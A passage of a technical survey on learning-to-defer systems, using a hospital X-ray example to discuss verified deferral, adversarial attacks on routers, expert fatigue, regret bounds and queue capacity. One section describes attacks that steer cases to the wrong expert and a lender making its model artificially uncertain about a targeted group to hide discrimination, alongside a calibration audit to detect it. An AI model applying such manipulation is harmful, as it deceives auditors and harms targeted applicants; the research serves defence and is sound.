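For b = 80, δ is about 1.39, and confidence is below 80% whenever the simpler condition holds. With two possible answers, the two conditions are equivalent. With ten, an input can fail the simpler condition at a confidence as low as 31%, so the verifier may fail to prove some true claims. Afzal and colleagues attach the condition to the network as a few extra layers, so existing verifiers can check it without modification. They ran the method on 8,870 benchmarks, each consisting of a network and a property. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Some runs timed out, so fewer than 8,870 produced proofs.

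One of their properties comes close to verified deferral. For every image near x₀, the network must either give the same answer as for x₀ or have a confidence below a threshold. In one example, a network recognised a horse with 85.6% confidence but classified a slightly altered copy as a deer with 24.1% confidence. The verifier proved that no wrong answer near the original reached 80% confidence. With a threshold router set at 80%, every image near the original would therefore either get the answer "horse" or go to a person.

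Such proofs are local, meaning that they cover only particular images and inputs close to them. To cover new X-rays, the hospital would have to run the verifier on each one as it arrives or prove something about all possible inputs.

The obvious global claim, that similar inputs always get the same answer, is false for any useful classifier. Somewhere there is a boundary between "fracture" and "no fracture", and two almost identical images lie on either side of it. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoided this by requiring agreement only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, relaxed the requirement further, so that it applies only if the network is confident about both:

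if x and x′ differ by at most ε, and both confidences are above τ, then x and x′ get the same answer

They argue that this is enough when people inspect the low-confidence cases. With a threshold router set at τ, the machine would never give different answers to two nearly identical cases that it keeps.

Global proofs are much harder to obtain than local ones. The 2024 method handled networks of up to 15 ReLU units, while the 2026 method handled one with 500 units and 561 inputs that recognises activities such as walking from sensor readings. At a threshold of 90%, with each reading (on a scale from −1 to 1) allowed to vary by 0.01, the proof took about 11 seconds. At 60%, the verifier found a counterexample. For a 300-unit network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, a proof with smaller variations took 146 seconds at a threshold of 99% and almost two hours at 60%.

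Even a global proof of this kind concerns consistency rather than correctness. A network that calls every X-ray healthy with 99% confidence would pass.

### When someone manipulates the routing

Proofs about small changes are most valuable when an adversary chooses the changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on the router in systems where developers train the router after fixing the classifier and the experts. An attacker might want to send cases to the wrong expert, or to a particular one. For example, a specialist paid per case could have an accomplice alter images so that the router picks that specialist.

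In a test with photographs from 100 categories and three simulated experts, an attack that misdirected cases reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. An attack that steered cases to the weakest expert reduced it to 13.4%. A router trained to resist such attacks kept accuracy at 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second, although its accuracy on unaltered photographs was lower, at 67.0%.

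The new training method has a guarantee, but it is not a verified deferral. It is a consistency bound like those for ordinary learning to defer, extended to the worst small change to each case. With no restriction on the models, it has the form

excess risk under attack ≤ ε₀ + C · ε₁

where ε₀ is the classifier's excess error, ε₁ is the router's excess surrogate loss, and C is a constant (about 0.69 for the logistic loss). This is an average over cases, and it concerns who receives them. The experts' own errors are part of the best achievable risk, from which the bound measures the excess, so the bound can hold however high they are.

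Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the alterations can affect the router but not the answers of the classifier or the experts. This is plausible for a radiologist, who won't notice tiny changes in pixels, but less plausible for a classifier that reads the same altered image. Montreuil and colleagues argue, however, that developers can protect each model separately.

The system's owner can also be the adversary. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model artificially uncertain about these applicants so that they face a long and discouraging review.

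Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is practical. Using credit data, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. They trained the model towards 60% confidence on this group. Its accuracy on the group went from 93.6% to 93.7%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Verifying that a system defers therefore doesn't show that the deferral is harmless. The lender could build a router that defers every application from the targeted group, and a verifier would correctly confirm that it does, even though the deferral itself would be the harm.

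Confidential Guardian is a method for detecting such manipulation by checking the model's calibration. A model that is right 94% of the time but only 60% confident is badly calibrated. An auditor supplies reference cases, and the lender must show that the model's average confidence is close to its accuracy at every level of confidence. The lender does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

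The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the credit model. For a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case. The check works only if the reference cases include enough members of the targeted group. A model can also fail without any misconduct, so Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as grounds for further investigation. Passing is evidence that the model's reported uncertainty is genuine, but the check does not cover how reviewers treat the people referred to them.

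### Where the proof stops

System risk is the sum of two probabilities:

R = P(kept and the machine is wrong) + P(deferred and the expert is wrong)

If a verifier has proved that the router defers on all of S, errors on S appear only in the second term, so the system's error rate on S is the expert's error rate on S.

In the hospital, the first term is 28 misreadings a day and the second is 30. Even with a perfect proof covering all 300 hard X-rays and every slightly altered version of them, the expert would still misread 30 a day. The proof would be equally valid if the expert's error rate on these X-rays were 20%, which would mean 60 misreadings a day, or if the expert guessed by tossing a coin, which would mean 150.

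The proof still has some value. Suppose that without it, random noise from the scanner would make the router keep 50 of the hard X-rays each day. The machine would misread 14% of those, or 7, while the expert would misread 5, so the proof prevents two misreadings a day. If an attacker had designed the noise so that the machine misread all 50, the proof would prevent 45. The benefit depends heavily on how much better the expert is than the machine when the noise is accidental, but even a mediocre expert is a large improvement when the noise comes from a capable attacker.

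### Why the proof cannot cover workload

A verified deferral is a property of single inputs. Global robustness compares pairs of inputs, which makes it a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of a system. Athavale and colleagues (2024) check it by joining two copies of the network into one larger network.

Workload depends on a whole sequence of cases. The hospital might like to prove that the router never defers more than 300 X-rays out of 1,000:

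r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(x₁₀₀₀) ≤ 300 for all x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀

A verifier could in principle examine 1,000 copies of the network, but the claim is false for every router that ever defers. The router has no memory, so if it defers one X-ray, it will also defer 1,000 copies of that X-ray in a row. The claim can hold only under an assumption about which cases arrive, for instance that no more than 300 of any 1,000 are hard. Analyzing the network cannot establish that assumption, because it depends on the patients. The input x also omits when the X-ray arrived and how many files were already waiting for the radiologist.

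Verified deferral can conflict with a limit on the expert's workload. If 900 X-rays from S arrive in one day, the proof guarantees that all 900 go to the expert. The hospital could program the router to stop deferring after 300, but then the router would not defer the 301st and the proof would no longer hold. Unless it can turn patients away, the hospital has to choose between a fixed limit on deferrals and a guarantee that the router defers every case in S.

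*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows how an attacker can exploit systems that abstain whenever they can't prove that their answer is robust. By tampering with the training data, the attacker can make such a system abstain repeatedly. The paper concludes that the fallback, which may be a human operator, must be able to handle the system's full load. It also calls for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. These would set a maximum on deferral, unlike a verified deferral, which sets a minimum.

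### Is deferral a safe state?

A defender of verified deferral might reply that deferral is a safe state in itself, whatever the expert's errors and workload, because the machine can do no more damage once it has deferred.

The research on certified low confidence doesn't quite support this. Bitterwolf and colleagues and Meinke and colleagues both mention calling a human and moving into a safe state as alternatives to each other. A car parked at the roadside is in a safe state, but if a car has just alerted its driver to take over at motorway speed, it is still moving and what happens next depends on the driver.

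When a system defers, both the wait for a person's answer and the answer itself can cause harm. The wait is harmless if nothing gets worse during it. A hospital that is relabelling old X-rays for research can leave the difficult ones for weeks, and a proof that the machine will not label them protects the archive from machine errors on those images until a person labels them. But the aircraft in the collision-avoidance example keep flying while a pilot thinks, and could collide before the pilot answers. For the loan applicants, a long enough wait has the same effect as a rejection.

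Between these extremes, the hospital has to weigh the harm from waiting against the expert's advantage. On the hard X-rays, the expert's error rate is 4 percentage points lower than the machine's. Suppose the delay harms 5% of these patients as badly as a misreading would. Deferral then leads to 30 misreadings and 15 harmful delays a day, 45 in total, compared with 42 misreadings if the machine had answered at once. If the delay harms more than 4% of these patients, the hospital would do better to let the machine answer, even though the expert is more accurate.

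A prompt answer can also do harm if it is wrong and the machine's would have been right. The hospital's averages don't show how often this happens. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, the machine would have correctly read 86% of the 30 X-rays that the expert misreads, or about 26. Deferral would also correct about 38 of the machine's 42 mistakes, so there would still be 12 fewer misreadings overall. But for those 26 patients, deferral would have caused the wrong reading. There would be fewer such patients if the expert and the machine tended to make the same mistakes, and none if the machine would also have misread all 30 X-rays.

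## Expert accuracy that changes with time and fatigue

So far, the hospital's radiologist has misread 10% of the hard X-rays, regardless of the hour or how many X-rays came before. Real experts' accuracy can change with time and with fatigue, and these two kinds of change have very different consequences for a deferral system.

Drift, in the narrow sense, is change in an expert's accuracy that would happen whatever the router did. A radiologist may read worse late on a Friday, or better after a year of practice. The expert's error then depends on the time t, and e(x) becomes e_t(x). Workload fatigue is change caused by the deferrals. If reading 400 hard X-rays tires a radiologist more than reading 200, the error on an X-ray depends on its place k among the day's deferred cases, and e(x) becomes e(x, k). A router can respond to drift without affecting it, but under workload fatigue each deferral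 changes the expert's error on the next deferred case.

### What studies of radiologists found

Several studies compare accuracy at different hours. In one, a workshop study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) cited by Mou and colleagues, 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. It was 81.39% in the middle of the afternoon and 73.95% after four o'clock. There was no evidence that their ability to find cancers changed with the hour. About two thirds of the test cases were healthy, so the morning drop in specificity would by itself add roughly 7 percentage points to the overall error rate. This is a large effect, but the repeated fall with a recovery in between doesn't look like simple tiredness. The test sets also differed greatly from ordinary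 screening, where far fewer than a third of cases are malignant.

Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) measured how much senior staff changed 117,402 draft reports written during everyday work by residents, who are doctors still training as radiologists. The drafts generally needed more changes as the working day went on, apart from a temporary improvement around midday that was weaker towards the end of the week. The number of changes is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a senior radiologist may rewrite a correct sentence or overlook a wrong one.

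AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, a radiology trade press report, describes a study of 10,090 body scans read by 32 fellows (doctors in specialist training). The study counted only errors that affected a patient's later care. The error rate was 1.1% in the first half of the day shift and 2.6% in the second. It was 2.5% in the first half of the night shift and 3.7% in the second.

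Other studies found such effects only in some readers. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) reported that less experienced radiologists asked for more follow-up imaging when they read three-dimensional mammograms later in the day, but reported no evidence of this among those with more than five years' experience. In a correction to a 2023 paper on fractures, Huhtanen and colleagues reported no statistically significant rise in errors on evening or night shifts, although the residents in their sample made more errors at night.

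Researchers have to count cases to separate drift from workload fatigue. They can't rely on the hour of the day, because a radiologist at four o'clock has usually read more cases than one at nine. The largest study to count cases, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), covers mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, read by 360 experts at their own pace and with breaks when they chose. Over the course of 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers that the experts detected did not change, and they raised fewer false alarms. They called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

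In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so the order of the patients can't explain the result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to call women back, rather than better at telling healthy tissue from cancer. The same shift could lead experts to miss some cancers elsewhere. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, analysed 2.9 million readings in Norway and found that false alarms and correct alarms became rarer later in a batch. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' summary of the Norwegian data, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, and detected cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000, a relative drop of 5%.

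Zhang and colleagues use a curve from a 1997 study of film mammograms, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, or 0.12 percentage points per case. The more recent English data show no loss of detection.

Neither figure transfers directly to a deferral system. The English experts controlled their own pace, and fewer than one woman in a hundred had a cancer they could find. A router sends a run of hard cases, and the radiologist may have little say over when they arrive. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that people in experiments know that a missed cancer will harm nobody, which may be why experiments often find a decline. A hospital needs to know how the error on deferred cases changes with the number already deferred, and none of these studies measured that.

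### A rule that knows the time

Drift is the easier problem. Mou and colleagues write system risk as a sum over time steps, and let both the router and the expert's accuracy depend on t. A decision at one step has no effect on the loss at another, so the argument for the best router still works, one step at a time. The best router defers a case at time t if

P(expert is right at time t, given x) ≥ P(most probable answer, given x)

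The right-hand side has no t in it, because the X-rays themselves don't get harder during the day.

Suppose the hospital's radiologist misreads 3% of hard X-rays in the morning and 17% in the afternoon, and that 150 arrive in each half of the day. The radiologist's average error rate is still 10%, below the machine's 14%, so a router that doesn't use the time of day sends all of them to the radiologist. The radiologist then makes 4.5 errors in the morning and 25.5 in the afternoon, or 30 in total. A router that uses the time of day gives the afternoon X-rays to the machine, which misreads 21 of them, reducing the day's total to 25.5.

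The original statistical bound allows for a regular pattern like this one, and the hospital's overall error rate is still 5.8%. But the bound compares a router only with others that don't have access to the time of day, and the overall rate hides a large difference between patients. If the easy X-rays are also spread evenly over the day, 3.7% of morning patients and 7.9% of afternoon patients get a wrong reading. The time-aware router reduces the afternoon rate to 7.0%.

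Knowing the time helps only if the expert is better than the machine at some times and worse at others. If the radiologist's error were 7% in the morning and 13% in the afternoon, and the machine's error were higher than both, deferring would be right all day and knowing the time wouldn't change the decision.

Mou and colleagues built two versions of a time-aware system called Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D). The simpler version has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. Its input includes whether the expert's last known answer was right. During training, the network receives this information for every case. In use, it receives the information only for deferred cases and keeps the last known result until the next deferral. Both versions use Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss with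 a deferral output that varies over time, and Mou and colleagues prove that both are consistent. For the recurrent version, the proof assumes the network is flexible enough to represent the expert's true chance of being right, given everything observed so far.

The main test used an existing dataset in which 2,571 online workers had each labelled 200 photographs from ten categories in a row. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Large drift therefore occurred in an easy task, but in fewer than 1% of these workers. Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 and created simulated experts whose accuracy followed the same curves, compressed to 50 steps. They also replayed the three workers' real answers.

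| Worker | Simulated: ordinary router | Simulated: time-aware router | Real answers: ordinary router | Real answers: time-aware router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Late decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% |

The figures are the accuracy of the whole system, with the recurrent version as the time-aware router. On the real answers, the gain for the third worker is too small to distinguish from chance.

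The gains persisted in the replay, although the simulation assumes that experts err equally often on every photograph and real people find some photographs harder than others. But Mou and colleagues had calculated each accuracy curve from the same 200 answers that they later replayed, so the router had learned in advance when each worker would lapse. Testing whether a worker would lapse at the same point on another day would require a second session.

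Most of the benefit came from the learned timetable. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped somewhat more when the expert departed from the timetable. When the expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five steps, feedback raised accuracy by up to 0.58 points. In another test, they extended the sessions by ten steps and made the third expert 10 points less accurate in those added steps than at step 50. The recurrent version then did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary router. Feedback also stops when deferral stops, so a system that no longer defers to a tired expert can't detect the expert's recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

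For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who follows the weekly pattern that Vosshenrich and colleagues found. They first scaled the pattern so that accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%, based on real radiologists' results for different diseases. At that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week. They therefore amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and they describe the result as a stress test. Under the amplified drift, the recurrent version raised the system's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. (AUROC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to an X-ray with a certain finding than to one without it.)

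The version before amplification may be more informative for a hospital. In that version, the simulated radiologist's accuracy varied by 19 points over the week, but the better choice between radiologist and machine stayed the same. By the sensitivity result for statistical bounds, system risk would still rise and fall with the radiologist's error. A hospital could therefore route its X-rays well and still exceed its promised 6% risk limit on Friday afternoons.

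Experts can also improve with practice. In a test on abusive tweets, Mou and colleagues simulated a person whose accuracy rose from 65% to about 94% over ten tweets. The recurrent router was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one.

In all of these tests, the expert's accuracy depends only on the time step. The simulated worker with the late decline becomes less accurate after step 30 even if the router has deferred nothing. The real worker became less accurate after labelling about 120 photographs in a row, and might have stayed alert if a machine had labelled most of them. Workload fatigue may well have caused the real worker's decline, but the simulation treats it as drift.

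### Fatigue that the router causes

Suppose that the radiologist's error on the k-th deferred X-ray of the day is

e(k) = 0.02 + 0.0005k

The radiologist's error rate starts the day at about 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each X-ray. Over an ordinary day with 300 deferred X-rays, this adds up to 28.6 errors, an average error rate of 9.5%. The hospital measures that average and uses it to plan for a day with 500 hard X-rays.

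| Plan for 500 hard X-rays | Radiologist's errors | Machine's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer all, as predicted from the 300-case average | 47.6 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Defer all, actual result | 72.6 | 0 | 72.6 |
| Defer none | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Defer the first 240 | 19.3 | 36.4 | 55.7 |

The hospital expects 48 errors and gets 73, more than the machine would have made alone. The prediction fails because the average error on the first 300 cases is a poor guide to the error on the 400th, where the radiologist errs 22% of the time. Deferring reduces errors only while the radiologist's error rate on the next X-ray is below the machine's 14%, and the two are equal at k = 240. Stopping there gives 56 errors. Even on the ordinary day, the hospital deferred 60 X-rays too many, although the radiologist's average error was well below the machine's.

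In this example, a router could find the best stopping point by comparing the radiologist's current error rate with the machine's. That rule works because the X-rays are all equally hard for the machine. Suppose instead that the machine misreads 8% of the first 250 and 20% of the last 250, which still averages 14%. A router that applies the same rule to each X-ray defers 120 of the first group, until the radiologist's error rate reaches 8%, and then 240 of the second group, until it reaches 20%. This results in 52 errors, compared with 41 if the machine had read the whole first group and the radiologist the whole second group.

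The simple rule tires the radiologist with X-rays that the machine could have handled nearly as well. Each deferral adds 0.05 percentage points to the error on every later deferral, so a router has to account for the effect on later cases when it decides whether to defer the current one.

Zhang and colleagues designed FALCON, short for Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation, to do such planning. It assumes that an expert's accuracy w depends on the number of cases k the router has deferred in a session. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

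w(k) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (k / k_peak)² up to k_peak

w(k) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(s · (k − k_mid))) after k_peak

Here w_base is the level towards which accuracy falls, k_mid is the midpoint of the decline and s is its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings for a session of 200 cases, the expert starts at 90% accuracy, is almost always right by the 10th deferred case, then falls to 85% at the 75th and 72% at the 100th. Only deferred cases cause fatigue. The expert doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh.

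Zhang and colleagues treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions that affect later ones. At each step, the state is the current case and the workload k. The router sends the case to the machine or the expert, and a correct answer earns one point. Each deferral to the expert raises k by one. The aim is to earn as many points as possible over the session while keeping the average number of deferrals between two limits.

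The router learns by reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions, which makes choices that led to more points more likely. If it defers too often on average, training adds a growing penalty for deferring, and if it defers too rarely, training adds a growing penalty for not deferring. For example, keeping deferrals between 55% and 65% of cases produces a coverage of about 40%. Because the limits apply to the average, a single session can fall outside them.

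To test FALCON, Zhang and colleagues created a benchmark called FA-L2D from four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. Each session has 100 or 200 images and a new simulated expert, whose fatigue curve has random parameters. The score is roughly the average accuracy across all levels of coverage. FALCON scored 74.0 on everyday objects, against 71.0 for the best of four earlier methods. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

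The lead grew with the expert's fatigue. With systems trained on the everyday objects for each pattern of fatigue, it was 0.8 points for an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 for one who tired normally and 5.0 for one who tired rapidly. Planning seems to account for part of this. Zhang and colleagues also gave an ordinary deferral system a memory and an estimate of the workload, but trained it without the decision process. It improved when few cases went to the expert and got worse when many did.

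Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts in these experiments are simulated. They also tried the curve from the 1997 study of film mammograms, and FALCON again performed best, but only the shape of the decline came from people. The answers were random draws with the matching accuracy, on images of colon tissue. The simulation treats every case as equally difficult and equally tiring, whereas a router sends people the cases most likely to be difficult and tiring. If radiologists behave like those in the English screening programme, FALCON's fatigue curve would make the router keep cases that it should defer. FALCON is also a training method and provides no bound on system risk.

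### Regret bounds when the expert reacts

Some research in online learning does provide guarantees for experts who change. In online learning, a system makes decisions one after another and improves as it goes. The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss over T cases minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

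*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* proves such a bound for a system that chooses between answering a case itself and consulting any of the experts available at that moment. The system finds out only whether the option it chose was right. The expected regret is at most

constant × T^(2/3)

where the constant grows with the number of options and the permitted size of the model's weights. Per case, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so a thousand times as many cases reduce it tenfold.

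The system sometimes picks an option at random to learn about those it would not normally choose. On the t-th case, it does this with probability 1/t^(1/3), or one half for the first few cases. At the hospital's 1,000th X-ray, the probability is 10%. Two of the three options are diagnoses, "fracture" and "no fracture", and the third is to defer to the radiologist, so about one X-ray in fifteen would get a diagnosis chosen at random. This may be acceptable for sorting news articles, one of the tasks in the paper's experiments, but it is hardly acceptable for treating patients.

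The paper also proves a faster rate, proportional to √T, but under a condition that rules out useful experts, so only the slower rate applies to a system with experts worth consulting. Each possible answer gets a score equal to its probability, and each expert gets a score of one minus their expected cost, which covers both mistakes and fees. The condition requires a single answer or expert to hold nearly all of the total score. The answers' scores add up to 1 and no expert's score can be higher than 1, so an expert can hold at most half of the total. An answer must therefore hold nearly all of it, and every expert's score must be close to zero.

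The paper's standard of comparison is a fixed strategy, which can still account for changes in the experts because the input includes the state of the system and, if necessary, the time. For example, the strategy could be "defer to this radiologist before noon". The bound also assumes that a single linear rule can match, on the surrogate loss, the best choice for each case separately. Changes in the experts' accuracy therefore have to be predictable from the input in a fairly simple way.

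The bound does not cover fatigue caused by workload. Its proof assumes that the whole sequence of inputs, available experts and costs is fixed before the router makes any random choice. Accuracy that drifts with time satisfies this assumption, because a radiologist who always tires at four o'clock does so regardless of what the router did at nine. Under workload fatigue, the radiologist's error on the 500th X-ray depends on how many of the previous 499 the router deferred, and some of those decisions were random. Adding that number to the input doesn't help, because the inputs would then depend on the router's choices too. The paper mentions clinicians whose accuracy declines with fatigue as a motivation, but its theorem covers them only if their fatigue depends on time rather than workload.

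Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a stronger standard of comparison in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, but their guarantee leaves the same gap. They compare their system with an ideal one that has the same information and may change its choice at every step. They prove that regret against this ideal grows no faster than about √T if the system has a sufficiently accurate model of how the forecasts behave. In their numerical forecasting setting, consulting an expert changes what the system observes but not the forecasts themselves, which is realistic for a forecasting program but not for a person who tires from being consulted.

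Ordinary regret can be misleading when the expert reacts to the router. In the example with 250 easier and 250 harder X-rays, the simple router made 52.1 errors. Ordinary regret compares this with deferring only the harder group, but holds the radiologist's fatigue at its level under the simple router. That gives 55.7 errors for the alternative, so the simple router looks better by 3.6. But if only the harder group had been deferred, the radiologist would have started it fresh and the total would have been 40.7, so the simple router was actually worse by 11.4.

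Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced a measure that corrects this, called policy regret, in 2012:

policy regret = learner's total loss − total loss if the best alternative policy had been in use from the start

The second term includes all the effects that the alternative would have had on the expert. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can keep policy regret low in every environment, because when an environment has unlimited memory, a single early mistake can cause losses forever. Low policy regret is possible if the effects of each action end after a fixed number of steps. Workload fatigue would meet this condition if a night's sleep removed it completely, and the hospital could then treat each day separately. Vosshenrich and colleagues observed weaker recovery late in the week, which suggests that some fatigue may last longer.

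Rotting bandits are a more specific model of the same problem. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. In a rotting bandit, which Levine, Crammer and Mannor described in 2017, an option's reward falls each time the learner chooses it. The tired radiologist is such an option, while the machine's reward stays constant. If the learner knows the current rewards, the best policy is always to choose the highest, which is why stopping at 240 was right when all the X-rays were alike. Seznec and colleagues showed in 2019 that a learner who doesn't know the rewards can still keep regret to roughly √T, much as in an ordinary bandit problem.

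In real deferral, unlike in the basic rotting bandit, cases vary, so the option with the highest current reward can be the wrong choice, as it was when the harder X-rays came second. Experts also recover when they rest, and they may need to warm up. In one of Zhang and colleagues' example curves, the expert errs 20% of the time at first and only 5% after a few cases. A router that compares that 20% with the machine's 14% error rate would never defer the first case, so the expert would never warm up and reach 5%.

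### Adding the expert's state to the input

A defender of the original theory could reply that changing accuracy needs no new theorems, because the features x can include anything, including the time of day, the number of cases the radiologist has read and the minutes since the last break. The existing theorems about e(x) would then apply.

Adding the time t to the input x largely solves the problem of drift. The deferral rule is otherwise unchanged, and its original bound holds if the training data are representative of later use. The practical difficulty is that the features have to capture whatever makes the radiologist better or worse. Time of day captures a regular afternoon dip in accuracy, but not the effect of a sleepless night.

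The reply fails for workload fatigue even if the hospital can observe the radiologist's state perfectly. In the example with easier and harder X-rays, the simple router had the exact error for every case and still made 52 errors when 41 was achievable. The original theorem treats each case in a population separately and doesn't account for the effect of one deferral on the next.

The population of deferred X-rays can also change. The hospital's records come from days with 300 deferrals, so they contain no examples with k above 300, but two fifths of the deferrals on the day with 500 are in that range. More generally, the router determines how often each value of k occurs, so every change to the router also changes the population that the bound applies to.

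The reply works better if it is modified to assume that the hospital knows how the expert's state changes. The hospital can then calculate the best policy for the whole day, and FALCON approximates this calculation. The guarantee then depends on the fatigue curve being right. In the evidence so far, the decline per case ranges from zero to 0.12 percentage points.

The hospital could also keep the old statistical method but treat each day, rather than each X-ray, as one observation. If it holds the router fixed, and days are independent and similar to one another, each day's error rate already includes any fatigue the router caused. But the sample is much smaller. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 10,000 independent X-rays give the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 95% certainty. If the same X-rays are counted as 20 days of 500, the margin is 27 points,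 and reducing it to 4 would take 1,000 days. These margins allow for days that differ as much as possible, so a method that uses the measured variation between days could give considerably smaller ones. The result would still apply only to days about as busy as the ones in the test.

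## Limited expert capacity

Expert capacity is the number of deferred cases that the available experts can decide in a given time. Even a radiologist who never tired could read only a limited number of X-rays in a day. The formula for system risk leaves capacity out, so even the best deferral rule can send the experts more cases than they can decide.

### Four kinds of limit

Researchers describe limited capacity in at least four ways:

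- a cap on the share of cases deferred, such as 30%
- a quota for each expert, such as 40 cases a day
- a service rate, meaning how many cases the experts can decide per hour or per day, with a queue for cases that arrive faster
- a deadline, after which an answer is useless

A cap on the share deferred does little to prevent overload on a single day if it applies to an average over many days. Suppose the hospital's router defers 250 of the 1,000 X-rays on nine days out of ten, and 750 on the tenth. The average is 300 a day, which satisfies a cap of 30%. If the experts can read 320 a day, they have time to spare on nine days but leave 430 X-rays unread on the tenth. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, mention a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

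A daily quota rules out the tenth day, but all 320 X-rays could still arrive at four in the afternoon. To know how long patients wait, the hospital needs a service rate and a model of the queue. (The budget in DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, is something else again. It limits how often developers consult the experts during training, not how many cases the experts get afterwards.)

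### How long a deferred case waits

The simplest model of a queue has the name M/M/1. Each M stands for "memoryless", which means that arrivals and completed readings happen at random, at a steady average rate, and that the time since the last one gives no hint of when the next will come. The 1 stands for a single expert, or a team that works like one. If λ cases arrive per day and the expert can decide μ per day, with λ below μ, then in the long run

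mean time from arrival to decision = 1/(μ − λ)

The hospital's experts can read 320 X-rays a day, and the router defers 300. The mean time to a decision is 1/20 of a working day, or 24 minutes in an eight-hour day, and the reading takes only a minute and a half of that. If the router defers 5% more X-rays, or 315, the mean time is four times as long, at 1/5 of a day or 96 minutes.

At 350 deferrals a day there is no long-run average, because the experts can read only 320 X-rays a day and the backlog grows by 30 daily. After a five-day week it reaches 150. When deferrals fall back to 300 a day, the experts can clear only 20 X-rays a day from the backlog, so they need seven and a half working days to catch up.

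These figures are rough. The model carries unread X-rays over from one day to the next, and at 315 a day the queue would take weeks to reach its long-run average. The average wait before a reading starts would be half as long if every reading took the same time, but longer if X-rays arrived in bunches. Still, in any queue with random arrivals, waits rise steeply as the load approaches capacity, and the radiologists' error rate doesn't reflect this.

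A deadline turns waiting into error. If the experts read X-rays in order of arrival, the share that take longer than a time t is exp(−(μ − λ)t). Suppose a reading is worthless after one hour, which is an eighth of the working day, and count every late reading as a failure. System risk then has three parts:

R = P(kept and the machine is wrong) + P(deferred, on time and the expert is wrong) + P(deferred and late)

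The hospital can defer all 300 hard X-rays to the expert or let the machine read some of them. As before, the machine misreads 14% of the hard X-rays and 28 of the easy ones, and the expert misreads 10% of the hard ones regardless of workload.

| Hard X-rays deferred per day | Mean time to a decision | Later than one hour | Failures per day among all 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24 minutes | 8.2% | 80.2 |
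| 290 | 16 minutes | 2.4% | 64.5 |
| 280 | 12 minutes | 0.7% | 60.5 |
| 265 | 9 minutes | 0.1% | 59.6 |
| 0 | none | none | 70.0 |

Deferring every hard X-ray is worse than deferring none, even though the expert is better than the machine on each of them. The best number to defer is about 265. The usual deferral rule can't produce this number, because each deferral makes other patients wait.

### When deferrals arrive all at once

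The M/M/1 model assumes that deferrals occur independently of one another. That is reasonable for broken wrists, but unfamiliar inputs often have a common cause. If a technician changes a setting on the hospital's scanner, every X-ray taken that day may be unfamiliar to the router, and it may defer all 1,000. The experts read 320 that day, which leaves 680. With room for 20 extra a day, they will need 34 working days to clear the backlog.

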